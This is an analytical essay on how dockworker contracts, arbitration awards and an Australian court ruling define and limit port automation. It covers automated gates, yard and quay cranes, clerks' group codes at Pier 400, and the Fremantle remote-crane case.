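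An automated gate uses cameras and radio tags to identify the driver, truck and container, then gives the driver directions, according to Assembly Magazine. The union objects to these gates because they need fewer clerks. Automated gates are also much more common than automated cranes. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the ten largest US container ports all had "process automation" such as automated gates in at least one terminal, and four had automated equipment for moving containers.

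Two details reported in FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* weakened the union's case. Sources said the gate had been in use since 2008 and that ILA members manually checked its work. If clerks did check it, the gate was not devoid of human interaction. At most it was semi-automated, and the question became whether the joint technology committee had approved it. Neither side answered FreightWaves' questions about that.

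The gate's age mattered less under the ban on full automation, because the 2018 contract prohibited the use of fully automated equipment during its term, and an old machine could still breach that. The rule on semi-automated equipment covered its "implementation", so an employer could reply that it had implemented the gate ten years before the rule existed. The union could also have relied on the clerks' jurisdiction, under which its members do the clerical work of receiving and delivering cargo. That claim does not depend on whether the gate is fully automated.

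The union had other complaints about enforcement. It had been waiting "almost two contract periods" for an audit of the jobs created by new technology, and it suspected that the two companies' computer staff in North Carolina were taking over its members' work. At the union's 2023 convention, Dennis Daggett had asked for "ironclad language and the actual intent of that language in writing".

For gates, the 2024–2030 contract comes close to that. At every transaction, a clerk must "visually confirm in real time (not from a recording)" that the truck and container match the appointment data. This specifies who acts, when, and what they must check, all of which the 2018 definition left open. The parties also narrowed the general ban from "equipment" to "container handling equipment". The ban probably no longer covers a gate that only records containers, so human involvement there now depends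 on the clerk requirement. That requirement does not limit how many gates one clerk may watch.

The same article forbids employers to use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions. Read literally, this is far stricter than the West Coast letter, in which the parties only agreed to discuss AI. But the next sentence refers technologies such as cameras that read container numbers to the joint committee, which would make little sense if all of them were banned. The article probably means that software may assist clerks but not replace them, and that the committee decides where the boundary lies.

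Some clerks also receive read-only access to the terminal's operating software, which shows who entered or changed information. If the records suggest that someone else is doing clerks' work, the union can ask for an audit. This addresses a practical weakness of the earlier contract, because a union would struggle to object to a computer taking over work without being able to see who or what is doing it. A terminal that has used technology in breach of the contract must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund, and if it refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold labour.

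### Buying and staffing new machines

Talks broke off again in November 2024. The union said it had "outright rejected" the employers' proposed language on semi-automated equipment, and the employers accused the union of trying to restrict technology already in use, according to JOC (2024). The contract the two sides signed on 11 March 2025 nevertheless has a detailed section on semi-automated equipment.

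Employers must now complete the approval procedure before buying any equipment, software or hardware that it covers. In the standard notification letter, they certify that they have not bought the technology and describe how it would affect safety and productivity, how many people would run it, and how each group's work would change. Under the 2012 contract, employers only had to notify the joint committee of a technology's "implementation". By then they might already have paid for it, which would give them a strong reason to treat consultation as a formality. Employers can skip the procedure for minor technology that reduces neither staffing nor hours, but only if the committee's two heads, one from each side, consent.

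The deadlock rules changed in the employers' favour. Local parties have 120 days to agree, and the joint committee has another 30. Unresolved issues then go within 30 days to one of two named arbitrators, who must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. Under the 2018 text, employers could not introduce semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed. Under the new text, an employer may go ahead after agreement "or upon completion" of the procedure. The union can therefore no longer claim a veto over technology that the contract permits. It still has much more time than the clerks on the West Coast, where an employer can switch on a new system 35 days after announcing it.

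The new article omits the 2018 requirement to work out head count, pay and similar hours for affected workers. USMX and the ILA agreed in their 2025 settlement that the 2018 terms would continue unless modified, so the union might argue that the requirement still applies. The new article does have a staffing guarantee, but only for yard cranes.

The agreement allows remote operation of yard cranes deployed after the signing, but the employer must give the ILA operator "control of the vertical and horizontal movement" of cargo going to or from ships and trucks. Each machine must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is working ships and trucks at the same time. When the terminal is working only ships, local negotiators set the number of operators, subject to approval by the national union and USMX.

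| Arrangement | Under the definition alone | New yard crane with ship and truck work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the cab | Permitted | Permitted |
| One remote operator per crane | Permitted | Permitted |
| One operator for several cranes | Permitted | Forbidden by the minimum crew |
| Person called only for exceptions | Permitted on the literal reading | Probably forbidden by the control clause |
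| Person who can only press stop | Arguably permitted | Forbidden by the control clause |

The East and Gulf Coast minimum rises with the number of machines, whereas the West Coast minimum for remote operators depends mostly on the kinds of work under way. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, according to Labor Notes. If the new rule covers all 36, the port will need 36 operators for them whenever ship and truck work overlap.

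The control clause is less certain than the minimum-crew requirement. An employer could seat one operator at each crane's controls, let software move the containers, and argue that it had provided control because the operator could take over at any time. An appendix on human operation weakens that argument by treating cameras, sensors and systems that steady the load as aids to a skilled operator. But it also cites ports where people handle complex tasks and "automation handles repetitive motions". If arbitrators accept that most of a crane's movements are repetitive, the clause could end up requiring little human control.

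It also leaves some work uncovered. Cranes often rearrange containers within the yard when no ship or truck is involved, and neither the control clause nor the one-per-machine minimum covers those moves. Clerks must enter the instructions for these moves, but nobody has to drive the crane. The section does not cover driverless yard vehicles either. For these, the union must rely on the general ban and, if the ban does not apply, on what it can negotiate or win in arbitration.

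A separate rule bars employers from using remotely operated quay cranes at any port until the contract ends in September 2030. DP World's plan for Fremantle would therefore be barred on the US East Coast, even with a full crew and a driver in control throughout. Unlike the general definition, this rule protects the driver's place on the crane.

Existing rail-mounted yard cranes keep their current staffing. The signed contract does not require employers to add one job per semi-automated crane at existing sites, although Labor Notes reported in January 2025, before the text was public, that they would add these jobs there too. An operator at Bayonne who handles several cranes can continue to do so until 2030.

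### "Full protections" and a "very clear pathway"

In *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), the ILA told its members that it had won "full protections against automation". Nearly 99 per cent of those voting approved the contract. In an ILA newsletter (2025), Dennis Daggett wrote that the proposals employers called modernization were "automation by another name". The newsletter also carried a joint description of the deal as a "win-win" that protected current jobs and set up a framework for technologies that would create more.

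Leech told a shipping conference in March 2025 that employers had "a very clear pathway" to move yard crane drivers into an office, which would save time at shift changes. Ports America had already developed the capability but held back because of "the structure of the old contract". It now planned to start "almost immediately" at some terminals. He accepted that a driver would still operate each machine and that employers could not "simply replace a person with a machine".

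Both accounts can be true of a newly deployed yard crane, which may lose its cab driver but must have an operator while ships and trucks are being served. An anonymous source had similarly told Fortune (2025) that ports would get more leeway on technology but have to hire workers when they introduced it. Before the deal, the union had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025). By that standard it conceded a lot, and "full protections" is an overstatement, particularly for workers at Bayonne and Norfolk, where existing cranes keep their smaller crews. Leech's description is closer to the contract's wording, although his "almost immediately" assumes that local unions will agree quickly. If they do not, the procedure can take seven months plus the length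 of the arbitration hearing.

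## Arbitration awards on which tasks still need a dockworker

West Coast arbitrators have had to apply the 2002 framework and the 2008 terms to machines and software that neither describes. In 2014 the Coast Arbitrator held that stacking cranes at TraPac, a Los Angeles terminal, were robotic technology even though people drove them remotely part of the time, and he refused the union's claim for more staff. In 2025 an arbitration panel held that marine clerks must apply certain digital codes that speed containers through Pier 400, another Los Angeles terminal. The panel did not decide whether clerks have any claim to codes that software applies by itself.

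These awards are a small and selected sample. Coast awards carry a number and a year, and if the numbers run in sequence, the Coast Arbitrator made at least 14 decisions in 2009. The winning side is often the one that makes an award public. ILWU Local 63, the clerks' branch at Los Angeles and Long Beach, posted the Pier 400 award on its website. The employers quoted the TraPac award in a 2019 letter that urged Los Angeles harbour commissioners to deny a union appeal against automation at Pier 400. Disputes that the two sides settle produce no award. The awards show how arbitrators apply the wording of a clause to a new machine, but such a sample cannot show how often dockworkers keep disputed work.

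### The 2008 exchange as a guide to meaning

John Kagel, then the Coast Arbitrator, described the 2008 bargain in a 2010 award (C-05-10). He called the repair work "a huge gain for the Union", which had agreed in return to "reinforce" the employers' right to use automated equipment. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes this passage and says Kagel referred to the same quid pro quo in 2009 and 2017. An index to the letter dates the award to May 2019, two months after the letter itself, but the letter's text and the award's number both indicate 2010.

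The employers attached the award to their letter but did not explain in the letter what the 2010 dispute was about or who won it. The passage shows how Kagel understood the bargain, but not how he applied that understanding. It still matters because arbitrators may only interpret the agreement, and their view of what each side gave and received affects how they read unclear words. "Reinforce" implies that employers already had the right to automate before 2008. Kagel's account could also help the union. If the union accepted robots in exchange for repair work, an employer who automates and gives the repairs to outsiders is taking the benefit without honoring the exchange, except at the red-circled terminals.

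### Stacking cranes at TraPac

At TraPac, driverless straddle carriers take containers from the ship to automated stacking cranes in the yard. When a stacking crane loads a truck or rail car, a union crane driver operates the crane remotely to help place the container.

The union claimed that the automated terminal needed more staff. Section 10 of the contract lets either side ask for a review when a new machine changes the number of people required. Kagel recorded that the union conceded there were no minimum crews for "fully automated equipment such as ASTs". The ASTs are probably the straddle carriers, which TraPac calls AutoStrads, although the employers' letter uses the same abbreviation for the stacking cranes. If they are the carriers, the union was asking for crews for the cranes, which need a driver for part of the job, and not for the carriers, which never have one. The letter quotes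 only four passages from the award and gives the union's case in half a sentence, so the union may have had better arguments.

The employers replied that the parties had added Section 1.72 in 2008 to allow this kind of equipment, and that in exchange the union had received all the repair work outside the red-circled terminals. Kagel noted that the union did not generally contest this history.

Kagel ruled for the employers on 6 May 2014, in award C-03-2014. TraPac had installed the cranes as part of automating the terminal. Before the 2008 negotiations, both sides had seen automated equipment at ports in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and Virginia, so the union knew what it was agreeing to. The cranes also worked robotically "no less than seventy percent of the time". Kagel concluded that the cranes were new technology covered by Section 1.72. Since the parties had agreed in that section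 that robotics would replace some equipment operators, he denied the claim for more staff.

Kagel did not present 70 per cent as a threshold in the passages the employers quoted. He gave at least as much weight to the reason for installing the cranes, and might have ruled the same way on a crane that worked alone half the time. He also counted time rather than lifts, so a crane that stores, rearranges and fetches containers alone for most of a shift is robotic by his measure, even if every delivery needs a person for the last few metres above the truck.

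Six weeks earlier, the Port of Los Angeles had set its own figure at 100 per cent of the duty cycle in its *Overview of Automated Container Terminal Technologies* (2014). Kagel did not need so strict a test, because he had to decide whether the parties had accepted that such a crane would replace operators, and a crane can replace most of its operators without replacing all of them. The 2018 East and Gulf Coast ban in the ILA's contract would not have covered the TraPac cranes either, because a person interacts with them, but that human share was too small to entitle the ILWU to extra crews under its own contract.

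The number of drivers a yard needs was at stake. In a hypothetical yard with 20 cranes that each need a person for 30 per cent of the time, assigning one driver to each crane takes 20 drivers per shift. If drivers instead take whichever crane needs them next, an average of six people at the controls can do the same work, before any allowance for peaks and breaks.

The union kept the remote driving work. A 2002 letter attached to the contract requires employers who use new technology for longshore work to assign that work to longshoremen, on the dock. At TraPac, the union failed to establish that this right to the work also guaranteed a number of jobs. In 2022 it won minimum crew sizes for remote operators through bargaining, but that agreement left TraPac's existing crews unchanged. Because the union had accepted the loss of driving jobs in writing, the TraPac award is weak evidence of hollowing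 out.

Each award covers only the issue in dispute, but the employers argued in 2019 that other terminals could automate as TraPac had. They relied on a "favored nations" understanding, which they trace to 1957, that any concession the union gives one company must go to every other member of the employers' association. They also told the commissioners that in arbitration the union had contested only the crews, never the right to automate.

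The union also put pressure on TraPac over safety. By late October 2014, three ILWU branches had kept the automated yard shut for more than a month over health and safety, according to ILWU Local 13's *Tri-Party Bulletin #01-14* (2014). The branches counted at least 11 collisions. They demanded safety procedures for the whole operation and wanted TraPac to hand the system over to union workers. The bulletin is the union's own account, headlined "Victory at TraPac", and it accuses the employers of threatening lawsuits and lockouts. Still, the episode shows that the union could contest how the machines ran even after losing the ruling on how many people should run them, because the contract makes the right to use labour-saving devices subject to its safety protections.

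At the time, single arbitrators decided whether such safety claims were valid, and the employers complained in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 2015* (2015) of a "patchwork of rulings". In the 2014–15 negotiations, the two sides replaced the single arbitrators with the present area panels, each of which includes a professional neutral arbitrator. The employers hoped that more consistent decisions would encourage investment in automation.

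### Earlier awards for the clerks

The 2002 framework reserves yard planning, described as "directing and executing the flow of cargo", for clerks. Arbitrators have enforced that wording several times.

In award C-03-2007, Kagel held that applying "YP codes" to containers in the terminal's records was clerks' work. Staff applied these codes during premounting, the practice of putting containers on truck trailers in advance. He reached the same conclusion about container holds, which stop a container from leaving. The person who places a hold may never touch or see the container, but Kagel based his decision on the hold's effect, which is to keep cargo from "flowing from the terminal".

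At Pier 400 the union also relied on awards C-10-2004 and C-14-2009. According to the union, the Coast Arbitrator had held that clerks' claim to yard planning applies along the whole coast, and that the framework's terminal-by-terminal language applies only to disputes over new technology. The union also said that in C-10-2004 he had given the framework priority over any history of who used to do the work. If that account is right, an employer cannot take a planning task away from clerks by having office staff do it long enough to call it custom. In its reasoning, the Pier 400 panel cited neither award by number, but it referred to "prior Coast precedents" in the clerks' favour.

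### Group codes at Pier 400

A group code is a digital label that lists a container with others that meet the same criteria. The most recent list at Pier 400, which APM Terminals runs, had 1,345 codes, about 1,200 of them active. Staff in the company's Office Clerical Unit, who are outside the clerks' bargaining unit, applied most of them. The union claimed the work in December 2023. The joint coast committee failed to agree in September 2024, and the case went to an area panel, which heard it in August 2025 and issued its award that November. The office staff kept the disputed work for almost two years after the union claimed it.

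The witnesses concentrated on a few codes. The panel treated each one as an example of all the codes with the same function, so its ruling on one "peel-off" code covered about 640 peel-off codes. The rulings in the Southern California Area Arbitration Panel's *Application of Group Codes at APM Terminals, Pier 400* (2025) were as follows.

| Code | Use at the terminal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| MOUNT | Identifies refrigerated containers to move from the automated to the conventional side of the yard for inspection | Clerks' work |
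| Peel-off | Lets certain customers book a pick-up and speeds their containers out | Clerks' work |
| Maersk Accelerate | May give a customer an earlier appointment | Clerks' work |
| HOT1 | Sends containers to an exchange area for later loading on trains | Clerks' work |
| HK | Serves "housekeeping" functions; an algorithm inserts it | Undecided |
| US Customs – Dock Exams | Software applies it automatically | Undecided |

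APM Terminals argued that the codes were mainly for billing. Its operations director, Peter Fierro, testified that they did not determine where a container went and had nothing to do with the flow of cargo. The employers' representative added that the codes created no work orders or instructions, which in his view set them apart from those in the earlier awards. The union replied that the codes routinely appeared in the instructions yard planners received, and that peel-off codes gave some containers priority over others. A union witness said these codes also let a large customer's cargo sit together, so nobody had to sort through the general stacks for it.

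Fierro's own evidence weakened the billing argument. He accepted that peel-off codes speed containers through the terminal and that a Maersk Accelerate customer may get an earlier appointment and so get the container out sooner. He also said HOT1 codes allow containers to move to the rail exchange area.

The evidence conflicted on whether peel-off codes decide where a container sits in the yard. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that they do not, and still ruled for the union. It reasoned from the 2007 award that if a hold affects the flow of cargo by keeping a container in, a code that gets a container out faster must affect it too. The panel did not deny that the codes could also be used for billing, but their effect of moving a container ahead of others was enough to support the ruling.

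At TraPac, by contrast, the employer's purpose in installing the cranes had counted in its favour. The difference probably comes from the clauses. In Section 1.72 the parties accepted the results of a kind of project, so an arbitrator must decide whether a machine belongs to such a project. The framework reserves a function for clerks, so an arbitrator decides whether a task is part of that function. The second kind of clause is harder to get around by renaming the task, but it may be too broad, since much of the data entry at a terminal can speed up or delay a container.

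The panel ordered APM Terminals to assign the four families of codes to clerks immediately. It sent the remaining codes back to the two sides for discussion and said it would decide on them if the sides could not agree. The award lists all three arbitrators and records no dissent, so the employers' nominee apparently joined a ruling against an employer. The award is called "interim", probably because the panel kept some issues open. It followed a full hearing with witnesses and a transcript, unlike the quick oral interim rulings that have no force as precedent.

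APM Terminals must also compensate the union for lost work. The company had argued, citing a "principle of finality" from an earlier arbitrator, Sam Kagel, that it owed nothing for the time before a ruling on these particular codes. The panel answered that earlier coast awards had already given clerks any work that directs the flow of cargo. An employer who waits for a ruling on each new code therefore risks having to pay for work lost in the meantime. The panel left the amount owed, "if any", to the parties, but ILWU Local 63 told members that appropriate claims "will be paid" and did not mention the codes the panel had left undecided.

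The award protects the clerks' jobs better than their use of judgement. If a customer has bought a faster service, the clerk who applies the code may have nothing to decide. The union would still get what it bargained for if the framework's purpose was to secure work. But if the purpose was to have a clerk direct the cargo, it would matter who decides which customers get priority, which the panel did not need to consider.

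### Codes that nobody applies

Deanna Tartaglia, a member of the office unit, testified that an algorithm in the terminal's system inserts the HK code and that the customs code is also applied automatically. Nobody disputed this. The panel noted that the union had complained about the company giving clerks' work to other employees. Since no other employee applied these two codes, the panel said it did not need to rule on them.

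Both sides had asked the panel whether marine clerks should have the work of applying and removing group codes that direct the flow of cargo. The question was broad enough to allow a ruling and did not mention who was already doing the work, but the panel narrowed it to match the union's complaint.

The two codes might well have passed the panel's test. A container that customs officers want to examine presumably has to wait or go somewhere it otherwise would not. In a container yard, "housekeeping" usually means rearranging the stacks, so the HK code would be closer to traditional yard planning than a code that helps a customer get an earlier appointment. If office staff had typed in either code, the union would have had a good case. The employer avoided a ruling on the codes because no person was doing the work.

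A future claim would need a different argument. The union could say that the framework assigns yard planning to clerks outright, including "the utilization of computer programs", so an employer breaks the agreement by leaving the planning to a program no clerk controls. The employer could answer that the framework lets it introduce technology and end assignments that become unnecessary. That answer is strong against a demand that clerks type in each code by hand, but weaker against a demand that they set the algorithm's rules and correct its mistakes, because those tasks still exist and achieve what a yard planner used to achieve.

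The union's success on the other codes could make this claim harder to argue. It had told the panel that the dispute did not involve new technology, which let it rely on a coast-wide right to the work. If it now objects to the algorithm, the employer can argue that this dispute does involve new technology and that the terminal-by-terminal language applies.

The panel's order is unclear about whether the parties must discuss the two automatic codes. In its reasoning, the panel sent back the codes it had "not discussed and addressed", which excludes these two because it had discussed them. In the formal decision, it sent back every listed code not named in the order's first paragraph. Read literally, that includes both automatic codes if they are on the list.

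The ruling gives APM Terminals a reason to automate more codes. Office staff may no longer apply peel-off codes, so the company can either pay clerks to do it or have software do it. The award does not forbid the software, though the company would first have to follow the framework's notice and discussion procedure. It could then switch the system on and leave the union to arbitrate. The penalty the parties added in 2022 might not deter the company either, because it also depends on an employer assigning work to the wrong people.

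### Tacoma's crane equipment

A dispute at Tacoma, Washington, raises the same problem with cameras or sensors instead of an algorithm. Husky Terminal leases quay cranes from the publicly owned port. According to a union petition in The Stand's *Longshoremen fight back against job-killing automation* (2026), the company asked the port in 2026 for permission to install crane equipment that would automate some cargo-handling functions and permanently remove the marine clerks who perform them. ILWU Local 23, the Tacoma branch, said dozens of workers would lose their jobs to AI equipment. The description fits optical character recognition, in which cameras read container numbers, but the petition mentions only "equipment".

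No award on the dispute appears to be public. The union instead petitioned the port's elected commissioners and had more than 4,100 signatures by 5 May. The Port of Tacoma (2026) listed no decision on Husky's request in its summary of their 7 May meeting.

The contract helps explain why the union went to the commissioners. ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Clerks' Contract Document* (2023), which covers 2014 to 2019, lists Local 23 as one of the branches it binds, so the 2002 framework applies to Tacoma's clerks. Under that framework, an arbitrator could assign clerks to correct misread numbers, but would have trouble ordering Husky to keep a clerk whose only task was to read the numbers. The port owns the cranes, so it can refuse the equipment entirely.

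*A line in the sand* (Angell, 2026) reports that terminals at Seattle and Tacoma, in Washington, have used character readers for decades, along with remote speaker boxes at the gates. Kesa Sten, president of the clerks' branch ILWU Local 52, told state senators that every gate booth had a clerk when she started, and that now "one person can do the job of five". She also said that automated gates let damaged containers through. If she is right, the cameras took over reading the numbers but not the rest of the clerks' job. An arbitrator applying the framework could assign inspecting containers to a clerk if the employer still wanted it done, but an employer may prefer to do without it.

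Some of the people Husky's plan would affect are those who would install the equipment. Dax Koho, a mechanic and public employee in ILWU Local 22, said "it just doesn't feel right at all" to be asked to install devices that eliminate jobs, according to a Tacoma News Tribune report quoted in The Stand's *Fighting automation* (2026).

The same approach has slowed automation in California. People at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach told the Journal of Commerce (2026) that a terminal that wants to automate now has to come to the port commission "hand-in-hand with the union." That would give the union a say over new machines that it does not have under its contract. The approach has worked less well with legislation. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped automated port equipment from using the state's power grid. The employers say political efforts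 "will not alter the terms" of the agreement.

The employers may also have a grievance of their own, because the union promised in Section 15 not to interfere with their right to use labour-saving devices. Some in the industry regard the petitions and lobbying as free speech by individual members. Others point to statements by the union's leadership, including its president's letter expressing "profound disappointment" at the veto. If the employers went to arbitration, the arbitrator would have to decide whether asking a public landlord to refuse a machine counts as interference.

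## Court rulings on what counts as automation

West Coast arbitrators have mostly ruled on who gets a task. At Fremantle, the judge, Banks-Smith, had to decide whether a change was automation, because the union's right to negotiate over it depended on the answer. She gave the word a fairly narrow meaning and judged the company's plan without considering what might follow it. US courts in the dockworkers' cases have instead decided when a union may enforce a promise of work that technology creates or changes.

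### A heading without a definition

Appendix 4 of DP World's agreement is headed "Automation". Its procedure starts when DP World chooses to make "a significant change to the mode of operation" of a terminal. The agreement defines none of these terms. Outside the heading, the word "automation" occurs only in a promise to offer retraining, where practicable, to employees whose jobs automation makes redundant.

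Once the company's board approves such a change, the company must tell its employees. It must also give the union its expected ship schedule, its forecast of idle shifts, its roster options, and the inputs and outputs of its labour model, though not the model itself. The two sides then negotiate over roles, rosters and staffing, most intensively between nine and six months before the change goes live. Between six and three months before, they refer any unresolved issues to a three-member panel, whose decision is binding. Working hours stay at 32 a week unless both sides agree otherwise. Anyone who loses their job because of the change receives 15 weeks' pay on top of the normal redundancy payment.

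Where the appendix does not apply, clause 45 of the agreement gives the union a weaker right. The company must tell employees about new technology that is likely to affect them significantly, for example through retraining or transfer, and must discuss it with them and the union. It must give "prompt consideration" to what they raise, but no panel settles the rosters.

DP World began consulting its Fremantle workforce in mid-2025 and made a definite decision on 2 February 2026. The union and employees maintained throughout that the remote cranes fell under Appendix 4, and the company asked the court to declare that they did not. Banks-Smith heard the case on 13 July and ruled a week later.

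DP World's broadest argument was that "mode of operation" refers only to yard equipment. The company calls Fremantle a forklift terminal and Brisbane a stacking-crane terminal. Since every container terminal has quay cranes, it argued, a change to those cranes could never be a change of mode. Banks-Smith rejected this because nothing in the agreement limited the appendix to the yard, and the phrase ordinarily means a manner of operating a terminal. The union can rely on that ruling if DP World later proposes quay cranes that work by themselves.

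The union also argued that any significant change triggers the appendix, whether or not it involves automation. Banks-Smith rejected this too. She gave weight to the heading and thought it odd that the retraining promise would cover only automation if the rest of the appendix covered every significant change. The union's own evidence also weakened its case. Paul McAleer, a former union official who had negotiated the original clause, said the two sides wrote it in response to DP World's February 2015 plan to automate all or part of its Sydney terminal.

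This ruling largely removed the most visible part of the project from the dispute. Banks-Smith acknowledged that moving a driver from the cab to an office "has the appearance of a substantial change". But a change of location is not automation, so the case came to depend on the software that would accompany the move.

### The desk and its software

DP World planned to copy the system it uses at Busan in South Korea, where it has introduced remote operation on 22 cranes, according to *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). The Busan desk has a joystick for each hand, four camera screens, a touch panel, and separate screens for the driver-assist system and crane management. The table shows how the company's witnesses said the main functions would change.

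| Function | In the cab today | At the remote desk |
|---|---|---|
| Soft landing | Fixed limits slow the hoist and the driver lands the container | Laser sensors adapt the slowdown; the driver still controls the hoist and locks or unlocks the container |
| Anti-sway | Fitted but switched off | The system tries to steady the load and tells the driver if it is not working |
| Twin-lift gap | The driver sets the gap between two short containers | Sensors measure the gap; the driver can override the measurement |
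| Trim and list | The driver corrects for the ship's angle and lean with toggle switches | The system measures and adjusts; the driver can turn it off |
| Collision detection | Sensors stop the crane before it hits something | A three-dimensional scan also warns the driver and slows the crane |
| Character recognition | The foreman records each container on a hand-held device | The system identifies containers in the background, with no part for the driver |

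Other alarms would sound if a container caught on the one below it, or if a load hung over the cab of a truck. Shane Freeman, a foreman who gave evidence for the union, agreed that the driver would still have to operate the crane when a collision or snag alarm sounded. But he regarded the collision alarm as automation because it "takes away their judgement" about when a collision is likely.

Drivers seemed to learn the new system quickly. DP World's operations director, Sean Jeffries, had taken two Fremantle drivers to Busan. He said that after two hours on a simulator, one was working a real crane at 40 container moves an hour and the other at 30, both faster than the current rate at Fremantle. Banks-Smith later treated this as a sign that the change in the driver's job was modest. It could also mean that the software had taken over some of the difficult parts of the job, but the judgment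 does not record the union making that argument.

### Who lands the container

The witnesses disagreed most about the last moments of a lift. Sean Pitt, the company's training manager, had driven quay cranes for 16 years and had also used the remote system. He said the driver keeps "100% control of the hoist" and makes sure the container lands correctly. The union's lawyer suggested that the driver would only oversee the automatic functions and step in when they worked imperfectly. Pitt replied that the functions start only after the driver has positioned the crane, and that they then work with the driver.

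Freeman, by contrast, understood that the driver waits for a green light and lets go of the joysticks, and that the crane then positions itself. He had worked on the wharf for 30 years but had never used the remote system. His account came from meetings and from the two drivers who had been to Busan, and he accepted that no company document described a hands-off landing. Banks-Smith preferred Pitt's evidence because it was first-hand.

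The two drivers did not give evidence, and their remarks reached the court through the minutes of an August 2025 safety committee meeting. One driver, asked whether the driver had full control at all times, said no. He said the driver had full control up to the landing, "where it is then assisted". The other driver also said no when asked a similar question: "assisted with final line up. This doesn't happen on current operations." He then drew a diagram and explained that the driver's hands stay on the controls and the driver commands the hoist. When the driver is not hoisting, the assist system does more, but the driver must still hold the joystick "to enable" it.

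The minutes are brief and not entirely clear. One plausible reading is that software makes the final sideways alignment while the driver lowers the container. The driver would then use the joystick to steer the crane for most of the lift and, near the end, to give the software permission to act. This reading would fit both Pitt's statement about the hoist and the drivers' statements about the line-up. Freeman would be wrong about the hands but partly right about who positions the load.

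Banks-Smith took the remarks into account but gave more weight to the second driver's explanation, and to testimony from Pitt and Jeffries that landings at Fremantle would remain under the driver's control. She added that a driver who briefly let go of the joysticks would not necessarily have lost control, since "there may be questions of degree". Her finding was about a planned system. DP World had not finished designing the desks and was not sure the system would match Busan's exactly. If the installed cranes land containers by themselves, the union could argue that the facts differ from those the court accepted.

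### The court's test

Each side had offered a definition that would have won it the case. McAleer said, in effect, that a crane with nobody in its cab is fully automated even if someone drives it remotely. Jeffries defined a fully automated crane as one meant to work without human intervention or direct control.

Banks-Smith started from ordinary usage. She took automation to mean processing tasks "without human intervention", generally through programming and sensors, whereas remote control requires "continuous human intervention". After reviewing the evidence, she gave a more useful test, writing that an automated process "substantially removes any active human input, skill or judgement".

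This wording avoids some of the problems with the ILA's phrase "devoid of human interaction". Because of the word "substantially", a machine can count as automated even if people still play a small part. A stacking crane that needs human help only when something goes wrong would very probably qualify. The word "active" should also rule out the argument that a crane is not automated because somebody in the control room could press a stop button.

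The end of the phrase is less clear. If a process is automated only when input, skill and judgement have all substantially gone, a crane whose driver holds a joystick while software chooses the path may fall outside the definition. If losing any one of them is enough, the same crane is automated, because the driver no longer exercises judgement. Banks-Smith did not have to choose between these readings, because she found that the Fremantle drivers would still use both judgement and control.

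She reached that finding partly by comparing the new software with what the cranes already had. DP World had likened its assist features to a car's automatic transmission and cruise control, and the union did not suggest that the cranes' existing sensors and cut-offs already made the driver's job partly automated. The new features therefore looked like improvements to familiar equipment. Banks-Smith also thought it sensible that neither side had turned to the literature on autonomous decision-making and human deliberation, so her test is based on ordinary language and industrial context rather than debates about AI.

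A narrow definition of automation hurt the union at Fremantle because automation triggered its rights. At TraPac, the ILWU lost under a broad definition because the arbitrator counted partly driven cranes as the robotics that the union had already accepted. Whether a broad or narrow definition helps a union depends on which rights or concessions the contract ties to automation.

### The foreman's button

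The court did find one piece of automation, in what the workers call "firing off", the foreman's task of checking and recording each container as it lands. Character recognition would make the foreman's button unnecessary and pass the information to the crane driver automatically.

Freeman called firing off a core duty. Banks-Smith accepted that automating it would reduce human input and that the foreman is integral to the working of the crane. But she did not consider the change significant. Foremen would keep their other duties, such as directing the gang and keeping people clear of the load. She expected no effect on the number of foremen, their training or their chances of promotion.

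DP World cited earlier cases on the meaning of "significant" in similar consultation clauses. The loss of three jobs out of 98 at a coal terminal was not enough to trigger the duty to consult, nor was the loss of 23 jobs among more than 3,000 employees at an aged-care company. The union did not respond to this argument, and Banks-Smith accepted the cases as part of the background. She also gave an alternative ruling that even if more of the project counted as automation, the change would not be significant. Crews and rosters would stay the same, drivers and foremen would keep their jobs, and any loss of work was likely to fall on casual workers.

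Employment effects are a reasonable measure for an appendix about roles, rosters and redundancy, but they would be a poor one for a rule meant to keep a person checking the software. Pressing the button takes the foreman only a moment, but he is on the wharf and can compare the system's list with the containers in front of him. A rule designed to protect that check would have to be based on whether anyone still makes it, however few jobs depend on it.

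### One project at a time

The union's larger worry, it told the court, was that remote cranes "portend" the complete automation of the driver's and foreman's jobs and are "a necessary step along the way". Jeffries had acknowledged that he could not say that the second driver's role on the ship would still exist in ten years, or that no crane driver would lose a job in 2030 if the project went ahead.

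Banks-Smith called the union's concerns understandable but said they "do not respond to what is actually proposed". Any further projects would be considered "at the relevant time, having regard to their particular facts".

The problem with this approach is that a large change can be made in small steps. Suppose that a lift requires ten judgements from the driver, and that each year the company runs a project that gives one of them to software. Each project removes only a tenth of the judgements in the original job. As a share of the judgements the driver still had before the project, that is a tenth in the first year, a ninth in the second, and a half only in the ninth. A court that looked at each project alone would probably find automation eventually, but by then the driver would have few decisions left.

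How much the delay hurts the union depends on whether the crews shrink in the meantime. If every driver is still employed in the ninth year, the union can use the appendix to bargain over all of their jobs. But the company could shrink the crews gradually, perhaps by not replacing people who retire. The last project would then affect only a few workers and might fail the test of significance as well. If three redundancies among 98 people are too few to count, as the earlier cases suggest, five separate rounds of three might each be too few, though together they would remove 15 jobs.

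Each accepted change also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. At Fremantle, the existing sensors made the new ones look ordinary. If the remote desks are installed, a later judge may hear the argument that cameras, adaptive slowdown and assisted alignment are familiar equipment that left drivers in control.

The case for judging only the actual proposal is nevertheless strong. Appendix 4 depends on a "definite decision" with board approval and a go-live date, and an unapproved project has neither. The company could not supply roster options for such a project, and the panel could not sensibly arbitrate the staffing of a system that nobody has designed. Predictions about technology are also unreliable. If a step towards automation were enough, almost any new sensor could require nine months of negotiation, even one that only prevents accidents. Banks-Smith's answer seems right,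 given the words she had to apply.

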